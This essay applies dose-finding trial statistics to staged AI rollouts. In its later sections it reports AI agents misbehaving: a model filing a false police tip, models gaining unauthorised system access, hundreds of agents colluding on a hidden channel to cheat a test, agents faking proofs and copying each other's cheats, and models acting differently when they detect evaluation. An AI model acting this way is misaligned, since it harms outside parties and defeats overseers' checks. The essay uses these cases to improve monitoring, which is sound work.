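| choose 15 mg a day | 75% | 55% | 0.26% |
| choose 30 mg a day | 60% | 38% | 0.35% |
| choose 45 mg a day, equal toxicity at all doses | 70% | 20% | 0.02% |
| stop, no dose works | 20% | 12% | 0.09% |
| stop, every dose is too toxic and none works | 12% | 70% | 23% |

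In the first five scenarios, then, the rule's decisions after this opening can change the chance of a correct decision by less than 0.4 percentage points. The EffTox software rounds these chances to whole percentages. The independence of toxicity and response matters here, because if toxicities occurred only in patients who didn't respond, the figure in the third scenario would rise to 5.5%.

Simulated trials in the sixth scenario often reach the opening, but the flaw looks beneficial there because the drug is useless and dangerous, so stopping after three patients counts as a success. The repaired design would usually stop one cohort later anyway. With a response rate of 8% and a toxicity rate of 65% at 15 mg a day, the published pathways end the trial after the second cohort about 75% of the time. So at most about 6% of simulated trials could end with a different decision, and in those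 the flawed version would score better.

Relying on the averages could have led the team to choose a worse setting. When the statisticians tried thresholds of 0.1 for both tests, the chance of correctly stopping in the scenario where no dose works improved by 30%. But the trial then always stopped after the opening above, and also after two patients had toxicities and a third had neither a toxicity nor a response.

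The repaired design still contains decisions that a committee might question. After the same opening, the second cohort at 15 mg a day has 20 possible combinations of results. If none of the three patients responds or has a toxicity, the next cohort goes back up to 30 mg, the dose at which all three earlier patients were harmed. If all three respond without toxicity, the next cohort goes down to the lowest dose. Three patients without a response cast doubt on the lower doses, and three responses suggest that even less of the drug might work, but a doctor would still want to hear this explanation before the trial began.

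The pathways exposed a second problem that averages hide. When one patient in the first cohort had only a response, one had only a toxicity and one had neither, the software sometimes recommended 30 mg for the next cohort and sometimes 45 mg. It has to approximate an integral over six unknown quantities, and the two doses scored so closely that small approximation errors could change the recommendation. In a simulation, some trials get the lower dose and some the higher, and the average combines them.

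A more precise calculation would have made the answer consistent, but the statisticians thought this could hide a useful warning. If small numerical errors change the recommendation, the data don't really favour either dose. So during the trial they repeated the calculation for each decision several times, and referred close decisions to independent clinicians and statisticians on the steering committee. In one invented sequence, the scores after 15 patients were far enough apart that the recommendation almost never changed between runs.

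Another team discovered a bad decision only when real patients' results led to it. Oron and Hoff recount a cancer trial, published by Neuenschwander and colleagues in 2008, that used CRM with 15 doses. The first 16 patients had no toxicities, and the investigators agreed to jump from the fourth dose to the seventh. The next two patients both had dose-limiting toxicities, yet the model recommended going up to the ninth dose. The investigators halted the trial, replaced the model and continued at the sixth dose, where two of nine patients had toxicities. One line in a list of pathways would have shown what the original model did after two toxicities in two patients at the seventh dose.

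### Similar averages, different tables

Matchpoint is a single trial, and its designers were looking for problems. Ji and Yang compared designs more broadly, using 2,447 scenarios from users of an online design tool. The mTPI, mTPI-2, BOIN and CRM designs chose the right dose about equally often, and only the 3+3 was clearly worse. In 1,000 computer-generated scenarios with a 20% target and one patient at a time, mTPI-2, BOIN and CRM again performed very similarly, and mTPI did slightly worse.

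Yet the tables of these designs differ in cells that trials often reach. After three toxicities in six patients (3/6), mTPI stays at the current dose and mTPI-2 steps down. At a dose with a true toxicity rate of 30%, a trial has about an 8% chance of reaching that cell through one toxicity in the first three patients and two in the next three. The limit derived above would therefore allow a visible difference in the averages. The difference stays small because a trial can recover. If it steps down unnecessarily, later cohorts may bring it back up, and if it stays when it should have stepped down, the next toxicity usually moves it down. The final recommendation can be the same either way, even though three patients have received a different dose.

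Ji and Yang also conclude from the tables that mTPI-2 is safer than BOIN. They give three pieces of evidence. In the user scenarios, mTPI-2 treated the largest share of patients at or below the right dose, with BOIN slightly behind. It also did best on this measure in a separate set of 42 scenarios. When they added up the differences between the two tables for up to 51 patients, mTPI-2 stepped down more often under most settings.

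The evidence for this is thin. By Ji and Yang's measure of safety, a design that gave every patient a uselessly small dose would score 100%, so designs that tend to step down score better whether or not this protects anyone. Ji and Yang also write that the two designs' tables don't differ much in general. With a 30% target, an acceptable interval of 25 to 35%, cohorts of three and up to 15 patients at a dose, direct calculation shows that the tables disagree in only one cell. When 3 of 12 patients have had toxicity, the observed rate is exactly 25%, which is BOIN's lower boundary in Ji and Yang's version, so BOIN escalates, while mTPI-2 stays at the current dose by a narrow margin. With BOIN's default boundary of 23.6%, BOIN also stays, which removes the disagreement.

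An independent comparison would help, since Ji and Yang helped to develop mTPI-2, and Yuan, who co-wrote the other large study, helped to develop BOIN. That study, *Accuracy, safety, and reliability of novel Phase I trial designs* (Zhou, Yuan and Nie, 2018), reviewed the main alternatives to the 3+3, and the FDA summarised its simulations when reviewing BOIN. Zhou, Yuan and Nie generated 1,000 scenarios with six doses and simulated 2,000 trials of up to 36 patients in each, with a 25% target. BOIN and the keyboard design, which is the same as mTPI-2, performed similarly on safety.

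The two studies disagree about the 3+3. Ji and Yang rank it last on safety. Zhou and colleagues measured how often each design chose a dose with a toxicity rate of 33% or more, and how many patients received such doses. BOIN did no better than the 3+3 on those measures, and CRM, mTPI and the keyboard design performed much like BOIN. The studies used different scenarios and definitions of safety, and either difference could change the ranking. The FDA's reviewers note that simulation findings generally depend on the parameters and models behind the scenarios.

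Ji and Yang's tables therefore show only that mTPI-2 is more cautious than mTPI at 3/6 and 4/9, and more cautious than CRM at 2/3. A safety board could reasonably choose mTPI-2 for those reasons without any simulation. The case that it is safer than BOIN is much weaker.

The same FDA review contains an example in which two rules have exactly the same average error and differ in the most alarming cell available. Its reviewers took a version of BOIN with a 25% target and gave the three possible toxicity rates unequal probabilities beforehand: 44% for a rate of 15%, 41% for the target, and 15% for a rate of 35%. Suppose all three patients in the first cohort then have toxicities. Stepping down is a mistake if the true rate is 25%, and staying is a mistake if it is 35%. The probabilities of these two mistakes are

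0.4116 × 0.25³ = 0.00643 and 0.15 × 0.35³ = 0.00643.

A designer who only wants to minimise the average error has no reason to prefer either decision. BOIN's formula happens to give "stay", so three more people would receive a dose that had harmed all three before them. The reviewers built this example deliberately, and the version of BOIN they endorsed gives the three rates equal probabilities. BOIN's separate elimination rule would also close the dose at 3/3. But a developer who borrowed the formula without the elimination rule could end up with a table that says "stay" at 3/3, even though the design's average error was as low as possible.

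### Measures between the cell and the average

Averages also hide how much single trials vary, but statisticians can keep their simulations and report how often something goes badly wrong.

Zhou and colleagues assessed reliability by measuring the risk that at least half the patients receive too high a dose and the risk that fewer than six receive the right one. Ji and Yang use the same word for the chance of choosing the right dose. BOIN and the keyboard design beat the 3+3 on both risks. The Bayesian logistic regression model, a design that refits a curve after each cohort and limits the risk of overdosing, had the lowest risk of overdosing half the patients, so a committee that considered only overdoses would have ranked it first. But it was more likely than the 3+3 to give the right dose to fewer than six patients, and it chose the right dose 5 to 10% less often.

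Oron and Hoff take this approach further in one experiment, simulating 2,000 trials of 25 patients, treated one at a time, with seven doses and a 30% target toxicity rate. Each trial tested a different randomly generated drug. They compared CRM with an early interval design and an up-and-down rule. The interval design changes the dose whenever the observed toxicity rate at the current dose leaves the 20–40% range. The up-and-down rule raises the dose after two consecutive patients without toxicity and lowers it after every toxicity.

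| Share of simulated trials in which... | CRM | Interval design | Up-and-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| the design chose the right dose | 53.0% | 51.4% | 51.3% |
| at least half the patients received the right dose | 43.3% | 39.9% | 11.9% |
| fewer patients received it than with an even spread over all doses | 29.4% | 29.4% | 13.7% |
| more than nine patients had toxicities | 5.1% | 10.3% | 2.7% |
| the dose went up right after a toxicity, or down right after none | 0% | 86.6% | 0% |

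The three designs perform differently, though most readers would think them interchangeable if they saw only the first row. CRM and the interval design often put most patients on the right dose, but in almost three trials out of ten they do worse than a plan that ignores the results. The up-and-down rule seldom does very well or very badly. Which is better depends on how much an investigator fears a bad trial, so averages alone can't determine the choice.

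The last row concerns coherence, the requirement that a rule never raise the dose immediately after a toxicity or lower it immediately after a patient without one. An interval design can break this requirement even if every cell in its table looks sensible. Suppose the first patient at a dose has a toxicity, so the trial steps down. Later the trial returns to that dose, and the next patient has no toxicity. The count is now 1/2, or 50%, so the trial steps down again, right after a patient without a toxicity. The decision is right for the total count, but it will confuse a doctor who remembers only the last patient. Oron and Hoff advise telling clinicians in advance to expect moves back and forth between doses.

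Oron and Hoff also tested a common defence of CRM: several of its supporters regard its tendency to settle on one dose early as a strength, because it suggests the model has identified the right dose. In their simulations with cohorts of two, about half the trials had assigned the same dose five times in a row by the eighth cohort, and 80 to 90% had done so by the twelfth. The trials that settled early were no more likely to be right than the others, and if anything were less likely. The debate continued in *Clinical Trials*, where Oron and Hoff (2013) published a rejoinder, *Small-sample behavior of novel phase i designs*. They acknowledge that their evidence for the instability of these designs is numerical and that they have no proof.

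For very simple rules a designer can replace the scenarios with a worst case, as Hather and Mackey did for the 3+3. In their worst case, the lower doses are harmless and all the others have the same unacceptable toxicity rate v. Let a be the chance that none of three patients has a toxicity, b the chance that one of the first three does and the next three include at least one more, and c the chance that at least two of three do:

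a = (1 − v)³, b = 3v(1 − v)²(1 − a), c = 3v²(1 − v) + v³.

The trial avoids an unacceptable recommendation only if it closes the first bad dose. It may do so immediately, with probability b + c. It may also pass that dose with 0/3, close the next one up, come back, and see at least two toxicities in the second three patients, with probability a(b + c)c. Adding up the cases in which it climbs two doses too far, three, and so on gives (b + c)/(1 − ac). The greatest possible chance of recommending a dose with toxicity rate v or higher is therefore

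1 − (b + c)/(1 − ac).

For v = 25%, this is the 57% that Hather and Mackey report. It falls to 45% for v = 30% and 12% for v = 50%. They use the same method to compare variants. A version that treats one patient per dose until the first toxicity has a worst case of 74% for v = 25%. A version with cohorts of four is safer by this measure, but it has at least a 30% chance of recommending a dose with a toxicity rate below 15%, even when higher doses would be acceptable.

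A figure like this is very useful in an audit because nobody can improve it by choosing favourable scenarios. It is also pessimistic, because few drugs are harmless at one dose and dangerous at the next. Software might come closer to that pattern, for instance when a new permission lets an AI agent delete files for the first time. Hather and Mackey found no obvious way to extend the calculation to more advanced designs, so a statistician would have to search for the worst scenario in those designs by simulation.

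### What the table leaves out

The 3+3 shows why a rule shouldn't be judged by its table alone. Its table takes a minute to read, and most of the decisions in it look reasonable. But in simulations by Zhou and colleagues, BOIN, mTPI, the keyboard design and CRM chose the right dose about 15 to 20% more often. The 3+3 stops as soon as it has six patients at a dose and has closed the next one, so it never collects enough evidence to correct an early run of bad luck, and no single cell in the table shows this.

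A table also gives every cell the same amount of space, however often trials reach it. The cell for 1/3 may decide the course of a third of all trials, while another may come up once in a thousand. A committee may therefore spend too much time on the rare cell and too little on the common one. The auditor can prevent this by writing the probability of reaching each cell next to its decision, under at least one acceptable and one dangerous event rate.

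Some of the most important choices, such as the size of the trial, don't appear in the table. In Matchpoint's second scenario, the design chose the right dose in 60% of simulated trials with 30 patients and in 80% with 60 patients. In the scenario where no dose works, the chance of correctly stopping rose from 51% to 78%. The rule for choosing the next dose was the same at both sizes, so someone reading only the pathways couldn't have told that 30 patients were too few for a dependable answer. The team knew this from the simulations and accepted it because the disease is so rare.

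The number of doses matters as well. When Oron and Hoff reduced it from seven to four, the share of trials that found the right dose rose from about 52% to between 75% and 78%, depending on the design. A deployment with many narrow stages may have the same problem, because each stage collects little evidence of its own.

A reader of a decision table also can't easily detect a slight bias that runs through the whole rule. Oron and Hoff gave the same CRM model three sets of starting beliefs. Under one set, the right dose was probably in the lower half of the range. That version performed best of the three when the right dose was the third of six, finding it 73% of the time. When the right dose was the sixth, that version found it only 7% of the time, compared with 29% and 41% for the other two. Each decision to wait for a little more evidence could look prudent to a safety board, but together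 these decisions meant that the trial rarely recommended the sixth dose when it was the best one.

A decision table can also understate risk when a developer gets repeated attempts. Suppose a protocol advances at up to two events in 300 sessions, for an accepted rate of 1%. At a stage where the true rate is 2%, the chance of two events or fewer is about 6%, and most committees would accept such a cell. Now suppose that after every failure the developer releases an update that changes nothing important, and the count restarts at 0/300. After ten attempts, the chance that the stage has advanced at least once is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%. The cell still shows 6%, and only a calculation over the whole rollout, by formula or by simulation, reveals the cumulative risk.

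The Matchpoint statisticians therefore used both methods. They preferred to correct the pathways first, paying special attention to the earliest results that would end the trial, and then ran the simulations. A change that improved the averages could spoil a pathway, so they had to repeat both steps. They also warn that if investigators dictate the decision for every conceivable sequence and adjust the model to match, the model contributes nothing. This matters less for an AI deployment with a simple table, because the committee may well want to set each decision itself. It would then have to simulate the table, since individually sensible decisions can still make a poor rule.

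### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

The FDA's review of BOIN shows how a regulator can use both kinds of evidence. Its statisticians examined the simulations, checked the derivation of the rule, and sent the applicants three rounds of questions. They found errors in the original paper, which had investigators step down even when the observed rate equaled the upper boundary. The corrected version has them step down only when the rate is above it.

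That change could have invalidated all the simulations, which had used the original rule. The reviewers concluded that it didn't, because no possible count in those simulations gave a rate exactly equal to the boundary. So the old and new rules had the same table for the settings that Zhou and colleagues had simulated, though they can differ for other settings. If someone entered 35% directly as the upper boundary, the original rule would step down at 7/20 and the corrected one would stay. An auditor can make the same comparison whenever a developer revises the wording of a protocol after simulating it. If every cell and the rules for starting, stopping and counting are unchanged, the old results still hold. If any cell has changed, the developer should show how often a rollout would reach it.

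Medical researchers have also written standards for what a dose-finding trial should disclose. *SPIRIT and CONSORT extensions for early phase dose-finding clinical trials* explains that the general guidelines didn't adequately cover trials in which investigators change the dose as results come in. The project therefore produced two extensions, SPIRIT-DEFINE for the protocol written before the trial and CONSORT-DEFINE for the report published afterwards. Solovyeva, Dimairo and colleagues (2023) describe how these were developed in *Development of consensus-driven SPIRIT and CONSORT extensions for early phase dose-finding trials*. Yap, who devised the dose transition pathways used in Viola and Matchpoint, is a co-author.

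CONSORT-DEFINE adds 21 items to the general guideline and modifies 19. According to *Enhancing reporting quality and impact of early phase dose-finding clinical trials*, reports of these trials are often inadequate, which makes it hard to base later decisions on them. CONSORT-DEFINE applies to drugs and to other treatments that investigators can give in different doses, such as radiotherapy and rehabilitation.

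Judging by the calculations above and the experience of drug trials, the division into two documents would suit AI deployments well. Before a rollout, the developer could publish the decision table, the assumed event rates and the simulated results for the whole protocol, including the share of rollouts that go badly. Afterwards it could publish the actual count at each decision, along with the table's decision and the committee's. Outsiders would need the first document to judge the rule and confirm that it was chosen before the results were known, and the second to check whether the committee followed it.

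## When incidents are rare, late or clustered

The tables described so far assume that events are fairly common, are discovered before the next decision, and happen independently. Cancer trials roughly meet these assumptions, but AI deployments often don't. A system may run for thousands of sessions between events, and its developer may learn of an event months later or find that hundreds of agents took part in it. An auditor can adjust the table to handle most of these problems, though some adjustments depend on an estimate.

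### Boundary lists for rare events

Interval designs advance whenever a stage has no events, however small the sample. With a target rate of 30%, even three patients without toxicity provide some evidence. But if a developer accepts a serious event in one session out of 10,000, BOIN would advance after 300 sessions without one, even though a stage with ten times the accepted rate would produce that result 74% of the time.

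When events are this rare, statisticians can replace the binomial model behind those designs with the simpler Poisson model. If each of n sessions has a small probability p of an event, the expected number of events is m = np, and the probability of seeing exactly x events is

e⁻ᵐ mˣ / x!.

If m events are expected, the probability of seeing none is e⁻ᵐ, which falls to 5% when m is about 3. This gives the rule of three: after n sessions without an event, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 3/n. So 30,000 sessions without an event support an upper bound of 1 in 10,000. To support the same bound, the developer needs about 47,400 sessions if one event has occurred and about 63,000 if two have.

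The same rule explains why driverless cars would need hundreds of millions of test miles. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, cite a calculation that a company would need 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its cars match the average American driver, who causes about one fatality per 100 million miles.

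A boundary list replaces the full grid with one row for each planned decision. The list below is for a limit of 1 in 10,000. The developer advances if a stage with an event rate exactly at the limit would produce this few events or fewer at most 5% of the time. The developer steps back if such a stage would produce this many or more less than 20% of the time.

| Sessions | Expected events at the limit | Advance | Hold | Step back |
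|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | never | 0 to 2 | 3 or more |
| 30,000 | 3 | 0 | 1 to 4 | 5 or more |
| 50,000 | 5 | 0 or 1 | 2 to 7 | 8 or more |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0 to 4 | 5 to 13 | 14 or more |

The two percentages are choices, and the ones used here make it harder to advance than to step back. As a result, the rule can hold back stages whose event rate is well within the limit. At 30,000 sessions, a stage with half the permitted event rate has only a 22% chance of advancing, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance. A developer who finds this too slow can accept weaker evidence or a higher limit, but should make that change before the rollout starts.

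### Checking the count more than once

The 5% in this list applies to each decision separately. A stage exactly at the limit has three chances to advance, at 30,000, 50,000 and 100,000 sessions, and about an 8.5% probability of advancing at least once. Engineers who watch a live dashboard make far more comparisons. If they repeated an ordinary 5% test indefinitely, they would eventually get a false alarm from a good release.

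Sequential tests allow for these repeated checks. One simple version compares two possible event rates, such as an acceptable 1 in 10,000 and a dangerous 3 in 10,000. After x events, with m expected at the acceptable rate, the data are

3ˣ e⁻²ᵐ

times as probable under the dangerous rate as under the acceptable one. The developer steps back if this ratio ever reaches 20. If the true rate is the acceptable one, the probability that this ever happens is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone looks.

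This freedom requires higher boundaries. At 30,000 sessions, the sequential test triggers a step back at nine events, while a 5% test used only once would trigger one at seven. At 100,000 sessions, the boundaries are 21 and 16 events. A developer who plans only a few decisions may therefore prefer to fix the decision dates and calculate the combined error rate.

Software companies already use sequential tests for canary releases. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, describe a method that lets Netflix engineers monitor a new version continuously while strictly controlling the probability of a false alarm. The tests compare whole distributions of measurements as well as counts, so they can also detect when a new version is slower for some users. The paper demonstrates the method in two Netflix case studies.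 The method should suit AI failures that a computer can recognise immediately, but it can't speed up the discovery of those that need a human reviewer.

### How far clean operation supports expansion

A developer with a clean record may want to know how much more it can safely operate its system, rather than whether the event rate is below a limit. Bishop and colleagues calculate the probability that the next period will also pass without a mishap. Their "confidence horizon" is the amount of future operation that the evidence supports at a chosen level of confidence.

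Before operation starts, someone must state the probability that the system has no dangerous fault. The method then makes the most pessimistic assumption about everything else. If this prior probability is 92%, a period of operation without mishaps supports 95% confidence that a further period five times as long will also be free of them. After 10,000 clean sessions, the developer could run another 50,000 at that confidence level.

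The 95% is calculated for the worst fault the system could have, one rare enough to stay hidden so far but common enough to appear soon. With these numbers, that fault has a 69% chance of staying hidden during the first period and an 84% chance of appearing during the next, longer one. The clean record lowers the probability of a fault from 8% to 5.7%. Multiplying 5.7% by 84% gives a risk of about 4.8% that the fault will appear in the next period, just within the permitted 5%.

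The horizon shrinks quickly as a deployment grows. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, a company operates five vehicles for two years without a mishap. If it kept the same five vehicles, it could be 95% confident about the next ten years. If it starts adding ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to ten months. Adding three a month for the first year, and ten a month after that, keeps the horizon from falling below about 15 months. The horizon would be even shorter for an AI service whose use doubles every month. However long its clean record, the service would complete another five times its past operation in about 2.6 months.

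The method's main weakness is the 92% prior. Bishop and colleagues consider a high prior plausible for simple safety monitors on machines in controlled places such as mines, but not for ordinary cars in traffic. It would be even harder to defend for a language model with internet access. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly wrong a pre-operation safety assessment can be.

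The method also gives no guidance after a mishap, because a single one disproves the hypothesis that the system is faultless and removes all confidence. Its inventors think this is reasonable early on but acknowledge that it is inadequate later, when even an acceptably safe fleet will have accidents. So for most AI deployments, the boundary list is a better basis for decisions. The confidence horizon is still useful for planning, since it shows how much a faster expansion weakens the same evidence.

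### Events that have not happened yet

A session with no reported incident may have been harmless, or its harm may not have been discovered yet. Cancer researchers face this problem with immunotherapy and other treatments whose side effects may take many weeks to appear. The trial would take years if they waited for every patient to complete a long observation window, but they would raise the dose too soon if they counted as safe every patient who had not yet had a toxicity.

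TITE-BOIN, the time-to-event version of BOIN, solves this by including in the decision table the number of patients whose results are still pending. *Dose finding studies for therapies with late‐onset toxicities* explains that statisticians can calculate the table before the trial, as they can for ordinary BOIN. *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions* gives these rows, among others, for a target toxicity rate of 20%.

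| Patients treated | Toxicities | Results pending | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 or 1 | escalate |
| 3 | 0 | 2 or 3 | suspend enrolment |
| 9 | 1 | 0 to 2 | escalate |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | escalate if combined follow-up is at least 0.77 windows, otherwise stay |
| 9 | 1 | 4 | escalate if combined follow-up is at least 2.15 windows, otherwise stay |
| 9 | 1 | 5 or more | suspend enrolment |

Combined follow-up is the total time investigators have observed the pending patients, divided by the length of the window. With a nine-week window, 0.77 windows is about seven weeks in total across three patients. Investigators used the design with a nine-week window in a kidney cancer trial, *Sitravatinib in combination with nivolumab plus ipilimumab*, because they expected some toxicities to appear late.

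Pending results don't always matter much. *BE-BOIN* simulated a design that also treats extra patients at doses below the one under test. Ignoring their pending results had a negligible effect on the design's operating characteristics. A developer could likewise use simulation to find out which pending sessions it can safely ignore.

For an AI deployment with a boundary list, the developer can count partly observed sessions as fractions. Suppose it has 30,000 sessions with no known event, 10,000 observed for the full window and 20,000 for a quarter of it. If events are equally likely to come to light at any time in the window, these count as 10,000 + 20,000 × 0.25, or 15,000 complete sessions. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 1 event in 5,000 sessions, and the developer should hold instead of advancing. If most events come to light late in the window, 15,000 is too high.

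None of the three decisions in a deployment protocol is exactly equivalent to suspending enrolment. During a hold, people keep using the system at its present scale, so sessions with unknown outcomes continue to accumulate. A developer worried about the outcomes of pending sessions may also have to stop admitting new users, and the protocol should specify when.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

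Pending-outcome tables work only if someone eventually discovers the event. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent the police a false tip about a murder, and nobody noticed for more than two months.

According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On July 18 the model filled out a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip in its own test logs 72 days later, on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website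 received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

If the tip had occurred in a staged rollout with the 28-day window typical of cancer trials, the developer would have recorded the session as clean on August 15 and could have advanced several times before September 28. A longer window would have helped only if it lasted at least 72 days, and the developer couldn't have known that number in advance. A better fix is to correct the old count whenever an event turns up, look up the decision again, and require the developer to reconsider every later advance that depended on the wrong cell.

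A deliberate search can also miss events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The company found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and in August the company found the fourth incident, from January, in that set. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

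Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about 1 in 120 million, which makes the record look much better than it is. The original three in 141,000 is 1 in 47,000. Most of the 481 million transcripts came from a deliberately wide search that included cases where Claude may have had no opportunity to reach the internet, so they are useful for finding incidents but make a poor denominator for the incident rate.

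A developer can estimate how many incidents its reviewers miss by planting artificial ones among real sessions. Suppose it plants 20 and the reviewers find 16. The best estimate is that they catch 80% of incidents, but with only 20 plants the true share could be as low as 60%. A cautious developer would then count 30,000 apparently clean sessions as only 18,000, which supports a limit of 1 in 6,000. This assumes that real incidents are as easy to recognise as planted ones, and a tip that went straight to a spam folder may well have been harder to recognise.

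### One attack, 700 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unsanctioned channel, and that within four hours they developed a cheat that worked on the whole test. METR's investigation found that about 700 agents joined the attack.

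Suppose a similar attack occurred in a rollout governed by the boundary list above, after 100,000 agent runs with no other event. If the developer counts the attack as one event, the list gives "advance", because it permits up to four. Counting each participating agent brings the total to 700, far past the boundary of 14 events for "step back". The decision depends entirely on how the developer counts, and neither count is satisfactory. Advancing after a mass break-in would be absurd, but 700 in 100,000 suggests that one run in 143 independently turns into an attack, which is misleading if the agents influenced one another.

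The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that behaviour probably spread through the group, but that it is still unclear how strongly. Agents seem unlikely to have found the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those who joined may have been the ones most inclined to misbehave anyway. The distinction is less important for a decision table, because events are not independent whether agents influence each other or share a temptation.

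The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case among 100 Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent discovered that it could redefine a theorem's symbols so that an unproven statement became trivially true. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick and reused it. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. A developer could count this as one flaw, 14 cheating agents or 34 false solutions.

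### Experiments on the spread of cheating

The best evidence that misbehaviour spreads between AI agents comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents wrote programs that had to pass several tests, one of which was faulty. An agent could honestly fail the faulty test or report it, or cheat by writing code to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

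In one experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. The models differed a great deal, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem over five rounds and could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

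That last comparison wasn't randomised, because most of the cheating neighbours had become cheaters during the experiment, and agents close together saw much of the same code. The experiments in which Vaid changed only the label on a cheat give stronger evidence of cause and effect. The results also depend on the task, since all 3,055 networked agents followed the rule on a second problem. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the figures don't show how often such outbreaks begin in real deployments.

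When cheating spreads between agents, a batch with no cheating can be nearly worthless as evidence. In each of two hypothetical systems, an average of 2% of agents cheat. In the first, agents cheat independently, so a network of 256 agents has a 0.6% chance of containing no cheating. In the second, one network in 15 has an outbreak in which 30% of agents cheat, and no agents cheat in the other networks. A developer who observes one network from the second system has a 93% chance of seeing no cheating.

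Survey statisticians have a standard correction for observations that come in groups. They divide the number of observations by

1 + (g − 1)ρ,

where g is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between its members. Suppose a developer reviews 30,000 clean sessions from 100 teams of 300 agents each. If the correlation is only 0.01, the divisor is 3.99 and the sessions are worth about 7,500 independent ones. The rule of three then supports a limit of 1 in 2,500 instead of 1 in 10,000. If the agents in a team always behave alike, the developer has only 100 observations, and up to 3% of teams could misbehave. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a more elaborate model, in which the assessor's confidence depends on the number of failures and on how many of them were consecutive.

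The simplest repair is to track both the number of separate outbreaks, divided by the number of teams or networks that could have had one, and the number of agents involved in each outbreak. The developer uses the first figure for the boundary list and sets a maximum for the second. If the maximum is ten, for example, an outbreak involving more than ten agents leads to a step back regardless of the list's result. Expanding from single agents to teams should also be a separate stage with its own count, because a model that seldom cheats alone may have passed the earlier stage honestly and still behave quite differently in a team.

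Detecting a cheat may not stop other agents from cheating. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and two cheated after a second. A developer who narrows a deployment after an outbreak of cheating should therefore probably clear or correct the agents' shared records before widening it again.

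### Systems that change during the count

The Poisson model assumes a constant event rate, but AI developers keep changing the system to lower that rate. After the Philadelphia tip and similar cases, Anthropic said it was modifying its training to reduce further misbehaviour. Bishop and colleagues warn against assuming that removing a fault from a machine-learning system makes the whole system safer. Repairs may just make the event rate fluctuate.

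Failure-free operation before a change can still support confidence afterwards, but it often adds little. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a driverless car that moves to conditions with fewer difficult situations. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new conditions and none from the old ones, the conservative confidence in the car is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises it only to 89.9%, and further old evidence adds very little. Even this gain depends on good reason to believe that the new conditions are no worse. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) mentions related methods for software updates, which also assume an improvement.

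Users change as well. The first people to try a new system may be careful enthusiasts, while later ones may look for ways around its safeguards or trust it with tasks they don't check. A cumulative count can hide a resulting rise in the incident rate. Suppose a deployment has two events in its first 90,000 sessions and four in the next 10,000. The total of six in 100,000 gives "hold" under the boundary list, but four in 10,000 would give "step back" on its own.

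The developer can therefore also apply a boundary to the latest 10,000 sessions. This boundary must be higher than the one listed for a single check, because repeated checks produce more false alarms. With a boundary of three events per block, a stage exactly at the limit would trigger at least one false alarm in 57% of runs of ten blocks. A boundary of four lowers this to about 17% and would still catch the four events in the example. A boundary of five lowers it to about 4%, but those four events would no longer trigger a step back.

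A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations of its risk assessment that models may notice evaluations more often than the company believes, and that their capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, test sessions increase the session count without adding incidents. A developer with 27,000 clean test sessions and 3,000 clean real ones should therefore use only the real ones for claims about real use. Those sessions support an upper limit of 1 incident in 1,000 sessions.

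A model that believes it is in a simulation may instead take risks it would otherwise avoid. In Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, though it was actually connected. This belief may not fully explain Claude's actions, because Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when researchers changed one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. A developer shouldn't assume that tests either exaggerate or understate the danger, and should keep the two counts separate until it has compared them.

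### Severity classes and grave events

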